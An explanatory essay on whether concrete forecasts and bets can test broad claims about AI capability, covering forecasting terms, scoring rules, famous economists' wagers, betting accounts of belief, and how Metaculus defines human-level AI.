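# Concrete predictions and bets as a test of abstract claims about AI capability

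## The dispute and the terms it uses

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often make abstract capability claims, which are broad statements such as that AI systems cannot really reason, or that they will soon do any job. Others reply by asking for a prediction with a date on it, or for a bet. This practice comes from forecasting, a field in which people give probabilities for future events and score their predictions afterwards. People disagree about whether it suits arguments about AI, because abstract capability claims rely on words such as "reason", "understand" and "general", for which no agreed test exists.

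In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini remarked that people with confident opinions about AI's future tend to keep them vague. Skeptics will say "AIs can never reason", but they avoid claims that a single game could refute, such as that an AI system will never beat a human at Go. Carlini sees the same habit in optimists, who say that AIs will be as smart as PhDs but not that one will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley.

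### A broad claim and a prediction in its place

Suppose that someone who believes AI systems cannot reason agrees to make a prediction instead. A suitable question is *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which the users clearthis and Caracoa posed on the forecasting site Metaculus, with a deadline of July 2025. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The sceptic predicts "no". The 73 forecasters who took part mostly agreed, giving "yes" a median probability of 1%. No AI system had solved one by the deadline, so "no" was correct.

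The prediction, unlike the broad claim, has a deadline and concerns an event that a stranger can check, but it has no bearing on anything after July 2025. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's model, Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Anyone who still holds that AI cannot reason has to account for these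 results, but they don't affect a prediction that said only "not before July 2025".

The broad claim also covers matters that the prediction leaves out, especially how the systems reach their answers and what to expect of them in other settings. *Semantic Deception* (2025) reports that language models, the text-producing systems behind Claude and its competitors, struggled with simple addition when misleading meanings interfered with the task. It concludes that the models rely on statistical associations from their training and do not reason abstractly, and it extends this warning to law, healthcare and education. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) gives a smaller example. After the word "smoke", a model often produces "fire" because the two words occur together in its training text, whereas a person infers that something is burning. Both processes lead to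 the same word, so a prediction about that word could not distinguish them.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters how a model reaches its answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust the systems, including in fields where nobody can easily check the answer. The article also describes a 2025 experiment in which Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University took the written steps that a model produces before it answers and replaced correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones. The model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that some of the best-known negative results came from a quirk of now-obsolete models, and that it is more productive to discuss what the systems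 can do.

### The vocabulary of forecasting

Operationalising a broad claim means replacing it with a specific question whose answer people can observe by a stated date. The event in the question is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for whatever the dispute is about. For example, solving a Millennium Prize Problem is an imperfect proxy for reasoning, because nearly all human mathematicians reason well without ever solving one, and a machine might solve one by a method that critics would refuse to call reasoning.

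Many proxies in AI are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to test AI systems. MMLU, for example, is a 2020 test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, close to the human expert level of about 90%. After that, they write, leading models scored so similarly that the test hardly distinguished them. They also raise the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A model that scores 95% on a reasoning test may have learned the test's format and be unable to reason.

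Resolution is the decision on whether a prediction came true, and resolution criteria are the rules, written beforehand, for making that decision. The criteria can change the answer. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the system to work on its own and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. The Riemann proof met neither condition on the day of its release, since Alpöge had guided the work and published computer code rather than a journal article. Without such rules, even a fairly specific prediction can be ambiguous. Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted in January that AIs would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, concluded some months later that the prediction had clearly failed, and then found the matter "a bit more ambiguous than I assumed".

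A probability forecast attaches a number to an event. On the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), 230 forecasters jointly gave "yes" a 38% chance in late 2025. Betting odds express the same belief as a pair of stakes. A probability of 38% corresponds to odds of 38 to 62, so a person who holds it should think it fair to risk £38 on "yes" for the chance of winning £62. The expected gain (0.38 × £62) and the expected loss (0.62 × £38) are both £23.56. Someone who thinks "yes" is more likely than 38% expects to profit from that bet, and someone who thinks it less likely would take the other side.

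Once the outcome is in, a scoring rule turns the forecast into a grade. The most common one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event it is

(forecast − outcome)²

where the forecast is a number from 0 to 1 and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 when the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 when it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. (Brier's original formula gives double these figures, and some published scores still use it.)

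Because the error is squared, forecasters can expect the best score by stating the probability they actually believe. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on average. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging to 60% worsens the average to 0.20.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about eight in ten occur. Carlini (2025) describes forecasts that were poorly calibrated. Carlini had asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. One question was about the share of human contestants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The readers' ranges were so narrow, and so far apart, that at most half of them could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. Everyone can be wrong together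 on a single question, but Carlini saw the same overconfidence on the others. Any reader could have answered "between 0% and 100%" and been certain of being right, so calibration alone does not make a forecast informative.

### Three positions on the test

One position holds that a claim is not yet useful if nobody can operationalise it. People who take this view think the claim's author has more work to do, even if the claim is true. Ren and Khoja (2025) come close to this view in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, where they call the phrase "AI is going to change everything" not very useful. They write that many listeners picture automated customer service and some retraining, whereas Ren and Khoja mean that AI will surpass almost all human intellectual labour within a handful of years. Because two people can agree on the phrase and expect entirely different futures, they published a list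 of dated questions with their own probabilities. Carlini adds that people in such a fast-moving field forget what they used to think impossible, and that a written forecast reminds them.

A short exchange on Arbital, a website where users could post and discuss claims, shows both the appeal of this position and a difficulty with it. One user proposed that claims are significantly more useful when they are fairly well specified, and put the gain at 30% or more. Another user replied that ambiguous claims can also be good for getting a quick sense of where people stand, and that the 30% figure did not make much sense. The first user admitted that making the claim unambiguous had been harder than expected.

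The opposing position is that people can soundly judge loosely specified matters without first fixing a precise question. Its holders can point to judgements that experts routinely make but could hardly restate as dated events. De Toffoli and Duede, for instance, argue that mathematicians have valued proofs for carrying ideas that other people can grasp and share, which a mechanical check of correctness does not supply. Mathematicians judge whether a proof gives understanding by reading it. On this view, counting only operationalised claims would push people towards the parts of a disagreement that are easy to settle, when they might learn more by working out which assumptions cause it. Resolution criteria also do not always remove the need for judgement. Ren and Khoja leave it to a named mathematician, Daniel Litt, to decide whether an AI has written a number theory paper worthy of a leading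 journal. The position still needs some way to tell sound judgement from confident talk, since a loose opinion can survive almost any outcome.

The remaining position is that concrete predictions are partial evidence for a claim but do not define it. A report by Sarma and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, largely drafted by language models under human direction and review, describes many faults in the benchmarks and forecasts that people use to track AI. Sarma and colleagues still conclude that forecasting is worth doing, provided that forecasters are explicit about what they are predicting and follow several capabilities instead of a single threshold.

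Commentators disagreed about what the Riemann proof showed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) mocked a dismissive 2021 label for language models in the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it showed the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely the level at which AI matches people across most mental work. Marcus pointed to Alpöge's guidance over several months and to the help of Lean and its vast library of checked mathematics, which has no equivalent in a field like medicine. If predictions are partial evidence, the two disagree about how much more probable such a proof is when AI has general reasoning ability than when it lacks it. Neither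 gives a figure for this ratio, which is called the likelihood ratio.

### What a test could be for

People also ask for predictions and bets for different reasons. They may want to find out whether a claim is true, whom to trust, or whether a speaker believes what they say. A prediction can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

The choice of proxy matters most for finding out whether a claim is true. The Millennium question with the 2025 deadline was a weak proxy because a person who thought AI would never reason and a person who thought it needed another two years could both have given 1%, so the outcome barely separated them. The Riemann hypothesis was arguably more informative. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who described it as the challenge people had most often named in advance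 as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Naming a challenge early guards against picking out an impressive result after the fact, but it does not make everyone accept the proxy, as Marcus's response shows.

Deciding which forecasters to trust requires a record of many forecasts. The proxy need not capture reasoning, as long as the questions draw on the skill one hopes to rely on later. A forecast of 1% on the 2025 question earned a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001, but almost everyone scored about that well, so the result did not distinguish any forecaster from the rest. Metaculus forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were in the 2040s as recently as July and at about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz acknowledges that many forecasters there do not keep their numbers up to date, and that the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Sarma and colleagues caution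 more generally that a forecaster may be well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions but poorly calibrated on distant, fuzzy ones.

Testing whether a speaker means what they say requires a stake they would mind losing. Someone who gives "yes" a 1% chance and then risks £99 on "no" to win £1 has given good evidence that they believe the prediction. They may still be wrong, and their reasons may have nothing to do with whether AI can reason.

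## What a bet does to a claim, and what refusing one shows

A person who risks £99 to win £1 shows confidence in a prediction. People who favour betting also expect it to improve the prediction, and much of the improvement comes before anyone pays.

Suppose someone says that AI will certainly transform the economy soon, and a listener offers to bet against it. The two must first agree on what would count as a transformation, by what date, and who will decide. In doing so, they may find that they expect much the same future and have nothing to bet on. If they do disagree, they need to set odds. A speaker who says "certainly" ought to be willing to risk £20 to win £1, since anyone more than about 95% confident (20/21) expects to profit from that bet. A speaker who will risk only £2 to win £1 is only about 67% confident. Writing the terms down prevents either of them from deciding afterwards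 that they had meant something milder. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan of George Mason University summarises a disagreement about AI's economic effects in a few sentences, calls the summary "vague poetry", and then sets out the literal terms.

When well-known people bet $10, they mainly risk their reputations. They would also do that by publishing a dated forecast, so the money is not essential.

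### The case for betting

Caplan's colleague Alex Tabarrok gave the argument its slogan in *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012). Nate Silver, who forecast elections for the New York Times, had offered a bet on that year's presidential race, and the paper's public editor objected. Tabarrok replied that the Times should require its pundits to bet. He proposed that the Times bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, choose the side at random, and tell him which side it had taken only after the election (quoted in Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*).

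Silver would then have no reason to favour either candidate. His expected gain would be zero whatever probability he published, but a bad forecast would still hurt him by making his gains and losses larger. If a ticket pays £10,000 when a candidate wins, and Silver has published a probability of 90%, the ticket costs £9,000. He gains or loses £1,000 if the candidate wins, and £9,000 if the candidate loses. The average square of these gains and losses is proportional to the Brier score, so a forecaster who dislikes risk does best to publish the probability he believes.

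In *Bets and Beliefs*, a 2013 Marginal Revolution post, Tabarrok explained the comparison between bets and taxes. A tax takes money from people who do something and also leads them to do less of it. Bets should likewise reduce empty talk, because people who may have to bet think harder and speak more precisely. Tabarrok held that even small bets change what people say.

On the blog Econlib (2021), Caplan calls his view of betting modest. He accepts that a single bet proves nothing, but thinks that it counts in the winner's favour and that a long winning record is a strong sign of good judgement. He expected his record to reach 22 wins out of 22 that month. But the record partly reflects his choice of opponents. The economist Scott Sumner, who admires it, finds many of the bets lopsided because the other side had taken a foolish position.

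Caplan also concludes that people who refuse to bet at all know, deep down, that they don't know what they are talking about. Robin Hanson, another George Mason economist, reasons similarly in *Suspecting Truth-Hiders* on Overcoming Bias. An inspector who finds a restaurant hiding things will suspect that it does so for private gain, and Hanson thinks that people who avoid incentives for accuracy deserve the same suspicion.

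### Bets as insurance

The economics blogger Noah Smith replied in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) that even an accepted bet may reveal little about belief. He had made two bets on US inflation, with pizza dinners as the stakes. In one, the economist Brad DeLong gave him odds of 50 to 1 that inflation would not exceed 5% within three years. Anyone who heard of this bet would infer that Smith put the chance of high inflation at 2% or more. But he had also made the opposite bet with Patrick Chovanec, at 25 to 1. If inflation stayed low, Smith would lose one dinner to DeLong and win one from Chovanec. If it exceeded 5%, he would win 50 dinners and lose 25, so he could not end up behind, whatever he believed about inflation.

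A bet can also insure against a loss elsewhere. For example, an engineer at an AI company is 90% sure that AI will keep improving quickly. She will earn £100,000 next year if it does, and £20,000 if progress stalls and the company fails. Someone offers her a bet in which she stakes £5,000 and wins £20,000 if progress stalls.

| | AI keeps improving (90%) | Progress stalls (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
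| Without the bet | £100,000 | £20,000 | £92,000 |
| With the bet | £95,000 | £40,000 | £89,500 |

By her own estimate, the bet costs her £2,500 on average. But it would double her income in the year when she would need it most, so she should accept if every doubling of income is worth the same to her. An observer who inferred her belief from the odds would conclude that she thought a stall at least 20% likely, twice her real estimate. A translator who doubts that AI will improve much might likewise bet that it will, to soften the loss of work if it does.

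People do think about such hedges. In a forum discussion of Smith's post, one reader recalled getting an unusually good job and considering buying options that would pay if the new employer's shares fell, but dropping the idea because staff had to disclose their holdings. Another mentioned that the physicist Stephen Hawking bet against the existence of black holes so that he would have some consolation if his life's work turned out to be about something that didn't exist.

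Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger at Marginal Revolution, went further than Smith and said that people's whole portfolios reveal their beliefs, whereas bets reveal "personality traits and public posturing". Caplan answered in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that nobody can work out from a stranger's investments what the stranger thinks about inflation, let alone about economic policy. Most people also leave their investments alone for years while their opinions change. Caplan attributes this to separate mental accounts. People may give inflation little thought when they choose a pension fund but think hard about it when they bet on it. Tabarrok added that markets offer far too few assets to cover every question, so most private bets are hard to offset. He had once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a particular question, and no market offers a way to hedge that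 bet.

Caplan and Tabarrok have the stronger argument about ordinary bets. A £50 bet does not insure anyone's salary, and the engineer's bet misleads only because it is large compared with what she stands to lose. But a stake too small to work as insurance may also be too small to discourage exaggeration. Cowen compares small personal bets to supporting a sports team. Some bets are much larger. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), one side put up $60,000 and the other $240,000. Stakes that large could work as insurance, so an observer has good reason to ask what else the bettors own.

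### Why sincere people decline

Cowen also objects that scholars should not feel obliged to bet, because he fears the obligation would become "a tax upon ideas". Caplan quotes and answers this phrase on Econlib (2009). His first reaction was that it would tax only false ideas. He then granted that it might also tax thinking out loud, and finally concluded that it taxes people who think out loud and refuse to back down when given good criticism.

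Cowen argues from history that science, journalism and business have long succeeded mostly without small personal bets, and sometimes while banning them. Hanson replies that successful institutions can still tolerate a good deal of hypocrisy, and that nobody should assume they are the best possible. Cowen's examples show that knowledge can advance without bets, but he also says that these fields rely on other personal stakes and on repeated market tests. He and Hanson therefore agree that speakers should have something to lose. A scientist whose result fails to replicate suffers for it, but a commentator who says that AI will never truly understand anything may never face a comparable test.

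Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, worries that a duty to bet might also lead people to repeat standard views to avoid challenges, and that society would lose some wild claims that happen to be true. Odds can reduce this problem. Someone who gives an unpopular idea only a 20% chance can still back it at 10 to 1 and expect to gain £1.20 for each pound staked (0.2 × £10 − 0.8 × £1). At even odds, the same person would have to stay silent or bet against the idea.

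People also refuse bets for personal reasons. Sumner wrote on Econlib in December 2024 that he doesn't bet because small winnings would not change his life, strangers might not pay, and a large stake would be his wife's money as well as his own. He also feels bad for friends who lose to him. He thinks that economics is mainly about choosing good policies and that betting encourages people to see it as a forecasting contest. Other people dislike gambling or have religious objections to it.

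A refusal can be hard to interpret even when the outcome is known. In 2009 the economist Greg Mankiw challenged Paul Krugman to bet on the Obama administration's growth forecast, which implied that the US economy would be 15.6% larger in 2013 than in 2008. Mankiw doubted the forecast, and Krugman did not take the bet. The economy actually grew by slightly under 6.3%, according to TheMoneyIllusion's *Who predicted what, when and why*. Krugman may have privately doubted the forecast too. But the economist Barkley Rosser argued at the time that the real dispute was whether the government's stimulus would work, which it could do even if growth fell somewhat short of the forecast. Other readers replied that Mankiw and Krugman had been arguing only about the forecast.

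How much a refusal reveals depends on how often sincere people refuse. Suppose that 95% of bluffers turn down a bet, and so do 70% of people who mean what they say. A listener who starts out thinking bluffing and sincerity equally likely should put the chance of a bluff at only 58% after a refusal, and the chance of sincerity at 86% after an acceptance. These figures are illustrative, but whenever most people of both kinds refuse, accepting a bet is better evidence than declining one. Caplan's suspicion is more reasonable when someone rejects every bet, at any odds, even on terms they choose themselves.

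### A bet on unemployment

In September 2013 Cowen bet Caplan that US unemployment would not fall below 5% in the next twenty years. Cowen would pay $10 at once if it did, and Caplan would pay $1 in 2033 if it did not. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2013) that these were the highest stakes Cowen would accept. The odds were more revealing than the sums, because Cowen had to be about 91% confident to expect a profit, while Caplan only had to think a fall below 5% had more than a 9% chance.

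The unemployment rate reached 4.9% in January 2016. Caplan (2016), in *I Win My Long-Term Unemployment Bet with Tyler*, explained that since 1948 unemployment had reliably fallen by about one percentage point a year after each peak. It had last peaked at 10% around January 2010, so he had expected it to reach 5% by January 2015, a year earlier than it did.

Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *The employment to population ratio, revisited* (2016). He admitted he had been wrong to stress unemployment over other measures. The share of the population in work had recovered much less, and he still thought something lasting had changed in the labour market. He also blamed the bet, writing that betting locks people into positions, gets them rooting for an outcome, turns the result into a matter of status and puts the winner in a mood to celebrate. He felt that he had won, because only he had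 admitted an error.

Smith addressed the broader question in Noahpinion's *Yes, the cyclicalists really won the bet* (2016). He attributed the weak recovery in Cowen's measure to the many baby boomers starting to retire. Among working-age people, about 75% of the fall in employment had reversed, so Smith concluded that Caplan had also won in spirit. He left open whether the remaining 25%, a little over two million people, reflected a lasting change.

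Caplan answered Cowen's complaints on Econlib. He argued that bets lock people in only by making them state a position clearly, and that rooting for an outcome does no harm if neither side can affect it. To the complaint about celebration, he replied that pundits who never specify what would count as victory celebrate all the time. He agreed that a lost bet does not disprove a theory, but thought it should lower confidence in the theory and in the person who held it.

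The written terms constrained Cowen. He could still turn to another measure, but everyone could see that he had first chosen unemployment. However, the bet was a weak test of whether the labour market had changed for good, because a single month at 4.9% was enough to end it. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that if unemployment had then risen and stayed above 5% for another 18 years, Caplan would still have won the bet, despite being wrong about the labour market.

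Some people stop disputing a claim after they lose a bet on it. When the economist Bob Murphy lost a bet about inflation in 2012, Caplan praised him on Econlib (2012) for not claiming to have been "really right". They still drew different lessons from the bet. Murphy concluded that he shouldn't bet against someone who had studied the US central bank since before Murphy was born, while Caplan thought the lesson was not to bet against the market for inflation-protected bonds.

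### A bet on metals

People have argued for decades over a wager between the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich expected population growth to exhaust the planet's resources, while Simon expected human ingenuity to keep them affordable. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally put $200 into each. Simon would pay the difference if the basket was worth more in September 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket was worth less. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich owed $576.07. He was unrepentant and, according to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor.

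In *Luck or Skill?* (2009), Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski replayed the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 periods, and the 1980s were among his 15 worst. He would also have won 59% of the 25-year periods. The ten-year periods overlap heavily, so they contain only about ten separate decades of evidence, and 61.2% is weak support for Ehrlich's view. In *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025), Hannah Ritchie looked at each metal and each decade separately and found that the two men would each have won about half the time.

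The choice of starting year matters over longer periods too. Kirchner reports in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that copper, adjusted for inflation, cost more in 2024 than in 1980 but less than in 1900.

Ritchie considers the bet a poor test because Simon and Ehrlich disagreed about the long run, and politics and temporary economic conditions can move metal prices for a decade. She still sides with Simon, because the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel as in 1900, yet prices have changed little overall. A much longer bet might have shown this, but as the economist David Henderson notes on Econlib, one of the bettors might not live to pay or collect. Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on terms for a rematch.

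### Belief as a price

The idea that bets reveal beliefs comes from philosophy. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Britain and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently proposed defining a person's degree of belief by the odds they would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the modern form. If 70p is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow, your degree of belief in rain is 70%.

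De Finetti's procedure gives people a reason to name an honest price, because the bookmaker decides afterwards whether they must buy or sell. Mahtani's *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* illustrates this with a fair coin and a ticket that pays £10 on heads. If you price the ticket at 80% of the payout, the bookmaker makes you buy it for £8, and if you price it at 20%, the bookmaker makes you sell it for £2. The ticket is worth £5 on average, so you expect to lose £3 either way, and only a price of 50% avoids an expected loss.

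The same approach gives an argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Someone who is 60% sure that an event will happen and 55% sure that it will not should pay 60p and 55p for the two £1 tickets. Together the tickets cost £1.15 and pay back exactly £1, whatever happens. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

Many philosophers now doubt that belief and betting are so closely linked. People's attitudes to gambling and their wealth also affect which bets they take, since a pound means more to a poor person than to a rich one. De Finetti suggested keeping the prizes small, but Ramsey had noticed that people may not bother about small sums. Cowen and Caplan ran into much the same difficulty about ninety years later.

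The offer of a bet can also change the belief it is meant to measure. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, point out that a person who offers you a bet may know something you do not, which is a good reason to revise your opinion before you answer. Betting can even change the event. Someone confident of falling asleep tonight may lie awake after staking a large sum on it.

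Mahtani raises a different problem, that many beliefs don't correspond to an exact probability. Asked how likely it is that a neighbour has a tin of sardines in the kitchen, you might say 0.352, but you could just as easily have said 0.353. Someone with only a rough range in mind can still bet, by refusing any odds inside the range and accepting odds well outside it. So a person with a sincere but imprecise opinion can reasonably turn down a particular bet.

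### When nobody can collect

A bet is worth something only if the event happens and the winner then receives a prize worth having. Ehrlich once said that he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. He was American, so he could have collected if he had won. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who bet that the world would end during the solar eclipse of August 1999 and stood to win a million pounds. However likely he thought the end was, the bet was worthless because he could never have used the winnings. A person who sincerely fears a global catastrophe therefore has no reason to make such a bet. People who bet on explosive economic growth face a milder form of this problem, because if they win, they will probably be richer and need the money less.

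One way round this is for the sceptic to pay first. The sceptic gives the pessimist £100 now, and the pessimist promises to repay a larger sum in ten years if the world is still there. If both could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the sceptic will want at least £163 back. A pessimist who gives catastrophe a 20% chance should agree to repay up to £204, because they see only an 80% chance of having to repay. But £204 amounts to interest of about 7.4% a year, and plenty of people with no fear of catastrophe borrow at such rates, so accepting the deal is weak evidence that the pessimist believes in the risk. The sceptic must also trust the pessimist to repay, and the pessimist gains only by spending the money before the catastrophe.

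Bets on some claims can never pay out because nobody can establish whether the claims are true. Weatherson (1998), in *On Uncertainty*, observes that bettors care whether both sides will come to know that a proposition is true, and don't directly care whether it is true. Ramsey avoided the problem by imagining a bookmaker with the powers of the Almighty, but real bettors have no such bookmaker. Suppose you are 90% sure that an AI system understands what it reads, and you think there is a 5% chance that anyone will ever devise a test both sides accept. If the chance of a test doesn't depend on whether the system understands, a ticket that pays £1 if the system is shown to understand is worth 4.5p to you, and a ticket that pays £1 if it is shown not to is worth 0.5p. If you are certain that no test will ever come, both tickets are worth nothing, and you could agree to odds of a thousand to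 one in either direction without expecting to lose money.

The bettors could agree to return all stakes unless someone settles the question. The fair price of the first ticket would then go back up to 90p, but naming a dishonest price would still cost you very little. If you overpaid by 10p, you would lose half a penny on average, because 95% of the time you would get your money back.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* suggests that the betting account of belief is incomplete in such cases. Some philosophers repair it by asking which odds a person regards as fair, whether or not anyone bets. This version allows people to have a degree of belief about whether machines understand, but it doesn't help Tabarrok or Caplan, because nobody loses anything by naming careless odds. For their purposes, the two sides must first find a question that somebody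 will be able to settle.

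## Turning an abstract claim into a question that can be settled

To make a claim such as "AI will soon reach human level" testable, people need an observable event, a deadline, a source that will show whether the event happened, and rules for odd cases. "Human level" could mean that a system does an office assistant's job for a month without help, and "soon" could mean by the end of 2028. The source could be an official statistic, a newspaper or a named referee, as long as it will still be available at the deadline.

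The odd cases usually take the most work. Suppose the question is whether a journal article will find that speech-recognition software makes fewer mistakes than people do. If an article finds that the software makes fewer mistakes in quiet meetings but more in busy streets, it is unclear whether the answer is "yes". An event can also fit the wording of a question without being what the question was meant to cover. For example, a government that took over a failing carmaker with a self-driving research unit would have nationalised an AI laboratory, even though nobody who asked about nationalisation had carmakers in mind.

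The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, dislikes both loose and strict wording for vague ideas. With loose wording, each forecaster answers a slightly different question, and strict wording takes a lot of effort. Sempere's forecasting group, Samotsvety, needed a definition of a "leading lab". A list of today's leaders would have missed any newcomer, so the group counted every lab that had, in the previous two years, carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever. That definition works only while somebody keeps good records of the size of training runs.

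Questions about how much labour machines have automated are even harder to settle. A restaurant owner may redesign the menu and service to suit machines instead of replacing the waiters one by one, which makes it unclear how much of the old work the machines do.

As a partial remedy, Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions about the same idea and combining the answers into an index. The index captures a fuzzy idea better than any single question, but it takes more resources, and forecasters can find very similar questions dull. Some ideas, such as AI "disempowering humanity", remain ambiguous even then.

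### Human level on Metaculus

Two Metaculus questions are the best-known attempts to pin down human-level AI. A user of the site, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the arrival date of "weak" AGI, and Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, followed seven months later with a harder version. Each question sets four tests that a single system must pass. The table summarises them from the copies in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. (Manifold is a site where people bet on such questions, mostly with play money.)

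| | Weak AGI | Strong AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Maths and programming | Match the 75th percentile of students in SAT maths, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with a single answer to each |
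| Games and manual work | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions |

In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. A Winograd schema is a sentence in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".

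Each rule prevents some disputes about the outcome but also moves the question away from what most people mean by human level. The two-hour Turing test excludes programs that get by on small talk, but it also requires a machine to pretend to be a person. A judge can identify many commercial chatbots, however well they converse, by asking for something their developers forbid.

The limit on SAT exams in the training data keeps out systems that have memorised the answers. It would also exclude a system that is brilliant at mathematics but was trained on a dozen old exams, and outsiders may be unable to check what data a developer used. The Atari game tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar quickly, and the model car tests whether it can handle physical objects, but a single task is a small sample of either ability.

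Both questions also require the system to be "unified", so four specialised programs joined together would not qualify. The system should be able to explain its answer to an exam question, for instance, or describe what it sees while playing a game. This rule does more than any of the tests to ensure that the system is general, but it is also the hardest to apply. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

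80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the strong definition is both too strict and too lax. A system that could do any remote office job would fail if it could not build the car, yet none of the tests involves pursuing a goal over a long period or having a new scientific idea. A handful of traders on Manifold put a 76% chance on "yes" in the market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* The trader who set up that market will decide it by whether the winning system feels like AGI, so the result will depend on the judgement that the four tests were supposed to replace.

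Metaculus has also changed the rules. By March 2026, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the strong version required only a 90% average on MMLU and no longer required 75% in every subject. Anyone who forecast under the old rule and never returned to the page had answered a slightly harder question.

The median forecast date for weak AGI was once 18 October 2025, according to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, but no system had been shown to meet the criteria by then. Late that month the median was 17 October 2027, and by mid-2026 Metaculus showed 3 September 2027. Over the same months, the median for strong AGI moved from June 2033 to November 2030, so the harder milestone came more than two and a half years closer while the easier one hardly moved. This may be because weak AGI now depends largely on whether anyone bothers to test a single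 system on an old Atari game. A trader who bet against weak AGI in the Manifold market gave the game and the "unified" rule as reasons.

### How much the wording matters

Metaculus could have chosen different events. Sarma and colleagues list several rival definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Another definition compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, including memory and reasoning; by this measure, GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. Others require a system to automate AI research or speed up economic growth tenfold. Some of these events could happen years before others, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

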